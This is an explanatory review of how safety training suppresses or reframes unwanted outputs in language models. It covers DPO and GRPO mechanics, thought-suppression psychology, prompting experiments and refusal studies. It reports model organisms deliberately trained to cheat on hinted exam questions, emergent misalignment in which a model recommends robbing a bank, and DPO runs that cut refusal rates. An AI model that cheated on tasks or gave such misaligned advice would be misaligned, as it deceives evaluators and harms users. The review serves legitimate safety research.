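# Suppressing versus Reframing Unwanted Outputs in the Safety Training of Language Models

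## What suppressing and reframing an output mean

Developers use safety training to reduce outputs they do not want from a language model, such as instructions for violence or attempts to cheat on a task. They can penalise the unwanted output until the model rarely produces it, or they can train the model to do something else in the same situation, such as openly declining, answering the legitimate part of a request, or reasoning about why the behaviour is wrong. Many people suspect that penalties only hide the behaviour, so that it returns after more training or appears in situations the training did not cover. Few experiments compare the two approaches directly, and those that come close use words like "suppression" and "refusal" for quite different procedures.

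### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with an assistant model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the assistant model, gives the name and Bush's dates in office, then stops.

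Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, a series of shorter training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days to train, and post-training took about nine. Safety training normally happens during post-training, after the model has already learned the unwanted material. Developers don't always want to remove that material. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but its own code should follow the best examples in its training data.

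### What each training method rewards

The usual post-training methods all adjust the probability of pieces of text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes several of them in one form. Each method works out the change to the model's weights that would make a piece of text more likely, then multiplies that change by a number. The text becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how the number is set.

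In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the text is a set of example responses and the number is always 1. The model learns to imitate the examples token by token, and no output is penalized. An unwanted answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and training raises the probability of the example.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov and colleagues train the model to minimise

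$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is a response's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen earlier copy. $\beta$ sets how close the model must stay to that copy, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Each update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to text that nobody has reviewed.

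GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, needs no example responses. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a grader scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers scores +1 and the other three score −1, the average is −0.5, so the good answer's advantage is about +1.73 and each bad answer's is about −0.58. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because GRPO scores only the model's own answers, it cannot penalise a behaviour the model doesn't produce during training or reward an alternative it never tries. The grader can be a model that has learned human preferences or, in the variant that Verma (2026) covers in *What Broke & Why*, a program such as a unit test.

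Unlearning is a family of methods for removing particular content from a model. The simplest, gradient ascent, applies SFT to the harmful answer with a negative weight, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. Negative preference optimisation is gentler and, as *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes it, uses only the rejected answers from DPO's pairs. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) recommends gradient ascent to developers who have only bad examples, but concedes that without good ones "we do not know which direction to go to generate good responses".

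### One request, four targets

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his former girlfriend has moved and blocked his number, and asks how to find her new address. A model without safety training might list people-search sites and ways to get the address out of her friends. A developer who wants to prevent that answer could train the model towards at least four targets.

The simplest form of suppression is a penalty on the unwanted answer itself. Gradient ascent makes that answer less likely but doesn't determine what replaces it, which could be a refusal, a reworded version of the same answer or nonsense. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, got something close to nonsense. They taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then applied gradient ascent to the cheating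 answers, along with ordinary training on hint-free questions to protect the models' normal ability. They measured cheating as the share of questions a model got right without the hint but switched to the planted wrong answer with it. On the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, that share fell from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the model now answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, down from 9.7% when it was cheating. It had stopped giving the planted answer but hadn't started giving the right one, which the penalty didn't require. On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the method did less damage but only reduced the cheating rate from 70.3% to 44.7%.

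The developer can instead supply a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." SFT makes this sentence likely, or DPO makes it more likely relative to the list. This gives the model a definite output to produce, but the same sentence would also fit a request about explosives or a forged prescription, so the training signal contains nothing specific to this man's request except that the list was unwanted. *BalDRO* (2026) warns of a shortcut in which the model learns to produce the refusal template in response to surface patterns in the input. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* adds that a model can learn to reply "I don't know" while the knowledge stays in its weights.

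In an example of open turning away, the assistant writes that it is being asked to locate someone who has cut off contact, and that it will not continue. The example can also begin with the first lines of the harmful list already written, so that the model learns to break off. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) propose something close to the first half of this, noticing the harm. They add a special token to the model's vocabulary to mark harmful content, because they think that training a model to switch entirely from unsafe answers to refusals makes it lose some of its abilities.

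The most detailed target reframes the request. The example response might treat the message as coming from someone who still has things to settle after a break-up. It would explain that the former partner has chosen not to be found, and that tracking her down would frighten her and could break the law. Then it would suggest an approach that lets her decide whether to respond, such as a solicitor's letter about shared property. This training signal includes an interpretation of the situation, a reply that fits it, and the reasons connecting the two.

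### Suppression, disengagement and reframing

In suppression training, the training signal specifies only that an unwanted output should not appear, as with a penalty or a stock refusal. Disengagement training teaches the model to notice unwanted content, stop, and openly turn away from it. Reframing training teaches the model to recast a request or situation and respond to it differently, often with reasons.

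"Suppressing" and "reframing" describe training signals, and one algorithm can carry several kinds of signal. SFT can deliver any of the four targets except the bare penalty. DPO suppresses on both sides of the pair when it prefers the stock refusal to the address list. When it prefers the reasoned reply instead, it reframes and also penalizes the list. With GRPO, the signal depends on the grader. A grader that only deducts points for the address list suppresses, while one that also scores how well the reply serves the man's legitimate needs pushes towards reframing.

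Researchers mostly use other terms, and their categories often don't match suppression and reframing as defined here. He et al. call every method they test "suppression", including SFT on correct worked solutions to the hinted questions. That method is much closer to reframing because it supplies a complete alternative, even though the solutions never mention the hint. Their "Prefix-SFT" cuts a cheating answer off partway, adds a corrective sentence and continues with correct reasoning, which amounts to disengagement followed by a replacement answer. *BalDRO* divides unlearning into "targeted" methods, which supply a substitute answer, typically a refusal, and "non-targeted" methods, which supply none. Both count as suppression here if the substitute is a template. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", puts lowering an output's likelihood and training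 a refusal into separate categories, but notes that such boundaries blur.

Refusals are hard to classify because they can be either suppression or reframing. "I can't help with that" is suppression, while "I won't help you find her, because she has chosen not to be found, but a solicitor can write to her about the flat" is reframing. Many safe completions, which are answers that give as much help as a safety policy permits, are also reframing.

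There is some evidence that the wording of a refusal matters. *Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*, a study by the company AE Studio, tested this in conversations that each opened with an unethical message. The researchers let the model answer freely, inserted a fixed polite refusal, or inserted a fixed rebuttal that objected to the request, and then looked at what the model did next. According to the study's conference abstract, rebuttals prevented further undesired outputs significantly better than polite refusals. The experiment measured how a model behaves when a refusal is already in the conversation. It did not compare a model trained on refusals with one trained on rebuttals, so it supports reframing as a training method only by analogy.

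### Three meanings of "it comes back"

When people say that suppressed behaviour comes back, they may mean rebound, in which further fine-tuning restores some or all of the unwanted outputs. That fine-tuning can use examples of the bad behaviour or harmless material such as mathematics.

They can also mean that the safety training never removed the behaviour. Without any retraining, a tester can get the old answer by putting the request in a form that the training did not contain, such as another language or a piece of fiction. The training worked on its examples but did not generalise to other forms of the request.

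They can also mean overshoot, where the behaviour returns stronger than it would have been without any suppression. Of these claims, this one draws most obviously on psychology. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) recounts that when people try not to think of a white bear, the thought can come to mind more easily.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A behaviour might disappear for every kind of prompt but return after a few hundred training examples, or it might still appear in response to unusual prompts but be no easier than before to train back in. Overshoot is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with an otherwise comparable model that was not trained to suppress the behaviour.

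### Faults planted on purpose

To test any of this, researchers need a model with a fault they can measure before and after treatment. They usually make one by deliberately giving a model a known fault, and they call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, argued for building such models to learn what causes failures and which remedies work. The post also describes a trade-off between pushing a model hard into misbehaving, which shows only that the behaviour is possible, and letting the behaviour emerge during realistic training, which gives evidence about how likely it is. One reader replied that the more artificial organisms were not particularly strong evidence about what happens in practice. This doubt applies with some force to questions of durability, because a habit trained in with a few thousand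 examples may be easier to remove, or to restore, than one that developed over the whole of training.

He and colleagues made their cheating models, which are artificial organisms, with 2,000 exam questions, 80% of which carried a hint naming a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had given that answer. GPT-OSS-20B took the hint 26.1% of the time before it was taught to cheat, and its cheating rate was 70.3% afterwards. SFT on correct solutions cut that rate to 5.9%. Retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating then raised it to 35.5%, while training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised it to 11.1%. Both increases are rebound rather than overshoot, because neither exceeded the untreated organism's 70.3%. The treatment that rebounded here was the one nearer to reframing, so a behaviour's return after a penalty is not evidence against penalties in particular until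 the alternative has been tested in the same way.

Other experiments start from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning a model on insecure code, as OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recounts. In OpenAI's own example, GPT-4o learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model listed robbing a bank first.

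In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper behind that page, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. They tested each model on 44 open-ended prompts and used a second model to flag replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not produce the effect. Reinforcement learning also produced it when the grader rewarded bad advice, even though a score carries far less information than a written example.

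Emergent misalignment has no single trigger, which makes it harder to target than a planted hint. It also shows that narrow training can have broad effects. If training on bad car advice changes how a model answers a question about money, then examples of good reasons might spread as widely, and much of the case for reframing rests on that hope. Good behaviour does seem to spread quickly in at least one case. After misaligning a model with insecure code, OpenAI fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code and measured 0% misalignment. OpenAI measured this during the retraining, so the result is evidence of how fast the misalignment can disappear, but not of how easily it would return.

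## Rebound in people, and in models told not to mention something

The idea that suppression backfires comes from psychology, where researchers have tested it for almost forty years. Their best-known result is that people who have tried not to think of a white bear later think of it more than people who never suppressed the thought. Psychologists call this a rebound effect, but in a model it would count as overshoot.

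### The white bear and the red Volkswagen

In the 1987 paper *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to sit alone for five minutes at a time and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. Half of them first tried not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they did, and then tried to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

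Students trying to suppress the thought of the bear still reported it more than once a minute. Many told themselves to think of something else, but the thought tended to return when they finished a sentence and fell silent. Students who suppressed the thought first and were then free to think about it reported it 22.06 times on average, counting bell rings and spoken mentions, compared with 16.38 times for students who began by thinking about it. After suppression, the rate of bell ringing also rose over the five minutes, while it fell in every other period.

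Wegner and his co-authors suspected that the rebound occurred because people had nothing in particular to think about instead. A student avoiding the bear looks at the light switch, finds it dull, and moves on to the table, thinking of each object as something that isn't a white bear. Later, the same objects remind the student of the bear. If that is right, a single substitute thought should leave fewer reminders. In a follow-up with 49 usable recordings, the researchers added a group told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind.

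| Group | Bear thoughts while suppressing | Bear thoughts while trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought of the bear first, suppressed second | 4.13 | 15.47 |
| Suppressed first | 9.17 | 34.05 |
| Suppressed first, with the Volkswagen | 5.94 | 21.00 |

Thinking of a Volkswagen instead did not reliably reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression, but afterwards the group given this substitute reported significantly fewer thoughts of the bear than the group without one. This is probably the human result closest to the case for reframing, since both groups tried to avoid the same thought and only one had something specific to do instead.

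The experiment was also small. Even during the suppression period, the students who suppressed without a substitute reported thinking of the bear more often than the students who had thought about it first, so they may simply have been more inclined to ring the bell. The time students spent talking about the bear is some evidence against this explanation. They spent 115.53 seconds after plain suppression, 65.18 after suppression with the Volkswagen and 64.87 with no earlier suppression, but those differences were only marginally significant.

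### Why a suppressed thought might return

Wegner later proposed ironic process theory, which divides suppression between two mental processes. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) describes one as a deliberate, effortful search for distracting thoughts. A dieter, for instance, might keep turning to holiday plans. The other is an automatic monitor that scans for the unwanted thought and needs very little effort.

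While the dieter has attention to spare, the search keeps the mind occupied and suppression works. But if the dieter also has to memorise a string of digits, the search falters while the monitor continues, and nothing offsets the monitor's sensitivity to food. The theory predicts that people under mental load will think of the forbidden thing more often while they are still trying to suppress it. It can also explain a rebound afterwards, because the search stops when people stop trying, and the monitor has kept the thought easy to bring to mind.

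*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews several other possible explanations. For example, people may push back against a prohibition, or they may notice the thought recurring and infer that they must want to think about it. Whether the result carries over to language models depends on which explanation is right. A model has no obvious counterpart to resenting a prohibition, but any system that checks its output against a forbidden item might have to keep some record of that item.

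Wang and his co-authors pooled 31 studies to test the theory's predictions. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Positive values mean that suppression backfired. During suppression without mental load, *d* was −1.38, a large effect in the intended direction. During suppression with load, it was +0.34, as the theory predicts. After suppression, it was +0.19, a small rebound.

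All these studies compared people trying to suppress a thought with people told to concentrate on it. The −1.38 is therefore less impressive than it looks, since people trying to avoid a white bear only had to think of it less than people trying to picture one. The +0.34 is also harder to interpret, because load disrupts concentration too, and part of the gap comes from concentrators failing to keep the thought in mind.

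The rebound is the least secure of the three results. It was no longer statistically significant after a correction for small-study bias, which can arise when journals favour small experiments with striking results. Wang and his co-authors caution that the correction can be imprecise when results vary as much as these do. But Niczyporuk points out that the effect ran in the opposite direction in 46% of the cases they analysed. An older meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), found a small to moderate rebound that was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, though few of its studies included such people. We can learn little from either result about the Volkswagen distractor. Wang's team left out experiments with a single prescribed distractor because they considered focusing on one thought closer to concentration than to suppression.

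### Evidence that suppression can work

Think/no-think experiments give nearly the opposite result. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and either recall its partner or keep the partner out of mind. In a later memory test, they usually remember the words they kept out of mind less well than words from pairs they never saw again after learning them. Niczyporuk considers this forgetting effect more reliable than the white bear rebound. Two meta-analyses found the effect in healthy people, but one found no significant effect in people with psychological disorders or related traits.

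Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. A white bear experiment names the forbidden thought, so participants must both avoid it and remember it, whereas a no-think trial shows only a cue. Niczyporuk doubts that this difference fully explains the disagreement, because people in white bear experiments do suppress a named thought while they are trying to. He allows, however, that leaving the thought unnamed might make suppression easier.

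Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, applied a version of the no-think task to people's own fears. They recruited 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and had each one list feared, neutral and hoped-for future events, with a reminder word for each. Over three days, 61 participants practised suppressing some of their fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. Each reminder appeared for four seconds, during which participants had to recognise the event it stood for and then block any thought or image of it. They repeated this 36 times per event over the three days.

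Right after training, participants remembered fewer details of the suppressed events than of comparable events they had not practised suppressing. If rebound were common, suppression should have made some fears more vivid. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears did report more vivid suppressed fears, but five reported that fears they had not suppressed became more vivid. Participants also reported less anxiety and depression after training, and the improvement in depression lasted three months. By the three-month follow-up, suppressed and unsuppressed events no longer differed in recall or vividness, though both measures remained below their starting levels.

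This is good evidence against the claim that suppression always backfires, but it isn't a clean test of avoidance alone. The participants looked at a reminder, recognised what it meant and then stopped thinking about it, which is somewhat like disengagement training. The experiment also had no group that learned to reinterpret its fears.

Research on emotion comes closer to that comparison. It distinguishes reappraisal, reinterpreting the situation behind a feeling, from expressive suppression, hiding outward signs of the feeling. Reappraisal is the nearest human equivalent of reframing, and studies have mostly found that it changes how people feel. The evidence on expressive suppression is less clear. *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024) reports two experiments in which each participant responded under different instructions. Hiding an emotion reduced negative feeling compared with both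 responding naturally and people's own general attempts to feel less. This complicates a simple analogy with training a model not to express distress, because concealment in people can apparently change the feeling as well as its display.

The belief that suppression does harm often comes from clinical evidence. People who score high on the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire about avoiding thoughts, tend to have more symptoms of depression, anxiety and other disorders. But many of its items measure whether unwanted thoughts occur, and Niczyporuk finds that in studies that score those items separately, there is generally little link between symptoms and suppression itself. People with more intrusive thoughts also have more to suppress. Even so, suppression does seem to fail in obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, and exposure therapy, which has patients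 face the distressing material, is an effective treatment for both.

### Telling a model not to mention sheep

The easiest way to repeat the white bear experiment on a language model is to put the prohibition in a prompt. *Don't Think of the White Bear* introduces ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts built for this purpose. Each gives a topic, forbids a word and then adds distracting text. A prompt might ask for a piece about farm animals, tell the model not to mention sheep, and then add that farmers often raise cows and pigs for food.

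The distracting text, which stands in for mental load, ranges from 0 to 1,024 tokens and comes in three types. Semantic distractors stay on the topic but avoid the forbidden word, syntactic distractors are grammatical sentences with little content, and repetition distractors restate the surrounding text. The team tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They measured the probability each model gave to the forbidden word after the distractor, rather than having the models write full replies.

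Their main measure is

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{forbidden word} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $\ell$ is the distractor's length, ranked from 0 to 1 within each model, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of the forbidden word when the distractor is among the longest 5%. An increase of one bit means that the word has become twice as likely. The researchers count any positive value as ironic rebound.

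Most models showed positive values soon after the instruction. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the increase with semantic distractors averaged 2.83 bits across the range of lengths (counting any decrease as zero), or about a sevenfold rise in probability. It averaged 2.58 bits with syntactic distractors and 0.31 with repetition. The researchers describe this order as the general pattern, but some models differed. Qwen3-14B had its largest average with syntactic text, and Bloom-560M did about as badly with repetition as with semantic text. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no effect, with averages of 0.15 bits or less for every type.

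The baseline is a problem because it comes from prompts that also name the forbidden word, only much further back. A positive value therefore shows that "sheep" is more likely shortly after the prompt mentions sheep than a thousand tokens later. A model might show the same pattern after "be sure to mention sheep", or after a passing reference to them, because language models often give higher probability to words that have just appeared. Showing that the prohibition backfired would require the word to be more likely after it than after a prompt that named the word without forbidding it. The measure also averages zero at the longest lengths by construction, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that rebound intensifies as distractors get longer.

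The team also switched off the attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Attention heads control which earlier words a model draws on as it processes text. Some heads lowered the probability of the forbidden word and others raised it, and 15 to 20 of more than a thousand accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound effect. The early layers, or stages of processing, mostly lowered the probability, while many of the heads that raised it most were in the middle layers. This suggests that copying and avoidance compete inside the model. It doesn't support the claim of overshoot, since heads that copy recent words would produce the same pattern.

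### Suppressed, mentioned and absent concepts

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the comparison that ReboundBench's main measure lacks. They gave models 136 writing tasks covering 17 concepts, such as white bears, knives and self-harm, each in several versions. The basic version of one white bear task was to describe an arctic environment. Other versions added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to allude to a large white arctic mammal, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

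They then trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to detect whether a concept was present. A probe gives a score between 0 and 1. If suppression made a concept more prominent than ordinary mention did, the score should be highest in the "do not mention" version.

Forbidding a concept left it much easier to detect than if the prompt had never raised it, but generally no easier than if the prompt had asked for it. At layer 16, halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.895 when the prompt asked for the concept, 0.829 when it forbade the concept and 0.260 when the concept was absent. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT gave the same order in tests where the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it.

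At layer 4, however, the score was slightly higher under suppression than under mention, 0.883 against 0.873. The last-token scores at layer 3 showed a larger reversal, 0.667 under suppression against 0.366 under mention. But the absent condition scored 0.389 there, so the probe scored a concept slightly lower when the prompt asked for it than when it was absent. That makes the reversal hard to interpret as a white bear effect. A few attention heads also gave the concept's words more weight under suppression, although average attention to those words was slightly lower.

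A probe can, unsurprisingly, find white bears in a model that has just read the words "white bear". The version that forbids only a description partly answers this objection, though "a large white arctic mammal" still describes one animal fairly clearly. The more practical question is whether the forbidden concept affects what the model writes.

The evidence that a direct prohibition keeps a model from using a forbidden term is weaker than it first appears. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that Llama never used the term after a direct prohibition, compared with 10.0% of replies when the prompt left the concept out. But they excluded failed replies from their analyses of suppression, and only 375 of 408 replies remain in the prohibition condition. If all 33 missing replies were failures, Llama used the term about 8% of the time.

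They also measured how close each reply was in meaning to the forbidden concept. Replies written under a prohibition averaged 0.284, slightly above the 0.275 for replies with no instruction and far below the 0.395 for replies to prompts that asked for the concept. The researchers interpret the small increase as semantic leakage. However, the average was higher still, at 0.299, when the prohibition was on something unrelated. A model told not to mention flowers wrote text slightly closer to white bears, on average, than a model told not to mention white bears, which is not what leakage from a specific suppressed concept would predict. Closeness is also not always a fault. When the forbidden subject was self-harm, models often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care, and a developer might well prefer that to a reply that avoids the subject entirely.

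### A plan in place of a prohibition

The clearest case of a negative instruction backfiring comes from a task with no harmful content. Developers sometimes have a question and a good answer but no reasoning to connect them, so they show both to a model and ask it to write the missing steps. They then train another model on these steps, and that model will have to reason without seeing the answer. This works badly if the first model merely justifies the answer it was shown.

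An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares that instruction with a neutral prompt and a positive plan, in which the model first writes a skeleton of labelled steps, such as planning, retrieval, inference and evaluation, with a short note on each. The model can note that a ratio needs calculating but should not give its value. It then follows the skeleton to write the full reasoning.

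To see how strongly the answer steered the writing, they measured what they call trajectory anchoring:

$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( U_t - V_t \right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the written reasoning. $U_t$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the model's prediction for token $t$ given only the question and the reasoning so far. $V_t$ is the same quantity when the model is also given the answer. The score is high if the answer makes each next token much easier to predict.

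On a rescaled version of this measure, reasoning from the neutral prompt scored 47.5. The instruction not to reveal the answer raised the score to 52.5, and a sterner version raised it to 52.7. The plan lowered it to 33.3. The original instruction also slightly reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on another scale, so it would have seemed to help in a check for visible leakage.

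This does resemble overshoot, because the neutral prompt showed the model the same answer without forbidding anything. Peng's team explain it through ironic process theory, arguing that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't show that the model keeps track of the answer in this way. The instruction also told the model to reveal the answer at the end, which might by itself have made the reasoning move more directly towards it. Besides being positive, the plan adds a stage of writing and requires the notes to leave out the answer's values. A positive instruction of the same length and detail as the prohibition would be a fairer test of wording alone.

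### From prompts to weights

A prohibition in a prompt adds words to the text that the model processes as it writes. It doesn't change the weights, so deleting it removes its influence completely. Suppression training does change the weights, so the trained model can refuse to list someone's possible addresses even when nothing in the prompt tells it what to avoid.

Experiments that prompt a model not to mention something can reveal only a limited amount about safety training. The usual explanation for why these prompts backfire is that the model has to represent the forbidden item to check its output against it, and the prompt supplies that item. A penalty during training might build a similar check into the weights, or it might just make certain answers less likely without any check.

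Suppression still affected Wegner's students in the next five minutes, whether through a set of reminders or an overactive monitor, but a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Prompting experiments can therefore test whether a prohibition backfires while it is in force, which in people seems to happen mainly under mental load. They can't test for the later rebound that made the white bear study famous. To test for that, researchers have to change a model's weights and then see whether further training brings the behaviour back.

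Developers can also write prohibitions into the training text itself, where the word "not" may cause a different problem. Ramnauth and Scassellati cite earlier findings that language models often treat a negated statement much like its positive counterpart, so that "not dangerous" still activates much of what the model associates with "dangerous". Something similar could happen in training. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token of an example more likely, and the sentence "the assistant does not help people make weapons" shares most of its words with the opposite claim. A model trained on many such sentences could learn the association between assistants and weapons better than it learns the "not". But this is an inference from the training method, and the earlier findings concern how models process a negated sentence, which may not predict what they retain after training on one.

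Peng and colleagues trained other models on the reasoning that each prompt produced, which gives rare evidence of a prompt's effects passing into weights. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on reasoning written under the prohibition than after training on neutral reasoning (51.5 against 50.8), but lower on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations (35.5 against 38.2). Reasoning written from a plan gave the best scores of the three on both tests, 56.3 and 39.4. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition unlike the training data, all three kinds of reasoning lowered the model's score, from 70.0 before this training to 33.3 with neutral reasoning, 35.0 with reasoning written under the prohibition and 40.0 with reasoning written from a plan.

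## What suppression training changes inside a model

Researchers have studied how suppression training affects a model by tracking probabilities during training and examining the parts of the model that produce a refusal.

### A loss that measures only a gap

The derivation of DPO helps explain why a penalty can have effects that nobody planned. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The model that strikes this balance best gives each response the probability

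$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would require summing over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov's team then assume that the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. That leaves the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where the margin $m$ is the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response. The original objective penalizes drift on any response, but the loss contains only the two responses in a pair.

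Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model starts as a copy of the reference, with both the preferred and rejected answers at a log-probability of −10, or about 1 in 22,000. After some training, the preferred answer has fallen to −12 (about 1 in 160,000) and the rejected one to −20. The log-probabilities have changed by −2 and −10, so the margin is −2 − (−10) = 8, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.371.

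| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.371 |
| Preferred rises | −6 | −14 | 8 | 0.371 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although a developer would much prefer the result in the third row. The size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.31, so further training still pushes down an answer that the model would almost never give.

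### Where the lost probability goes

Much of the probability that these two answers lose tends to go to text that was already likely. A model gives every next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. A training step that makes one token less likely raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. Researchers call this the squeezing effect, and a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar tendency within a single DPO update.

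In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the effect on Pythia-410M, a small open model that they trained on human preferences between assistant replies. Log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred replies, 26.35 for rejected replies and 27.55 for unrelated replies, while it rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely output. When they weakened the penalty on rejected replies that were already very unlikely, the log-probability of preferred replies rose slightly and that of unrelated replies fell by only 1.42 to 3.86. So at least some of the damage comes from continuing to penalise replies that are already very unlikely, which developers can avoid without giving up penalties.

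Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. This does no harm if the lost probability goes to a paraphrase, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can go to the opposite answer. They trained models on a single prompt that asked for a one-word reply to a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They argue that because a model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, raising one and lowering the other largely cancels out, and what remains of the update can favour a word that resembles neither.

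The same thing happened in training meant to make models refuse. Razin's team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to favour refusals over other replies. The model was already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both replies were refusals, and DPO trained it to prefer one refusal over the other. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar internal representations raised the rate instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised it, but by less.

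These failures depend on the preference pairs used, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that they happen in all DPO training. The results suggest that penalizing a response works best when the preferred response is clearly different. A reply that reframes a harmful request usually differs a lot from one that fulfils it, which is one reason to expect reframing to help within DPO, but this experiment did not test that.

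*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the penalty on rejected answers may also help DPO generalise better than SFT. The paper separates this penalty from DPO's push towards preferred answers. The penalty had no clear effect on familiar test data, but later in training it did shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data.

### Safety in the first few tokens

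In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's output, a pattern now known as shallow alignment. This is unsurprising because refusals in training data usually open with words like "Sorry" or "I cannot". Once a reply has begun that way, even a base model would probably continue it as a refusal, so training has little left to change after the opening.

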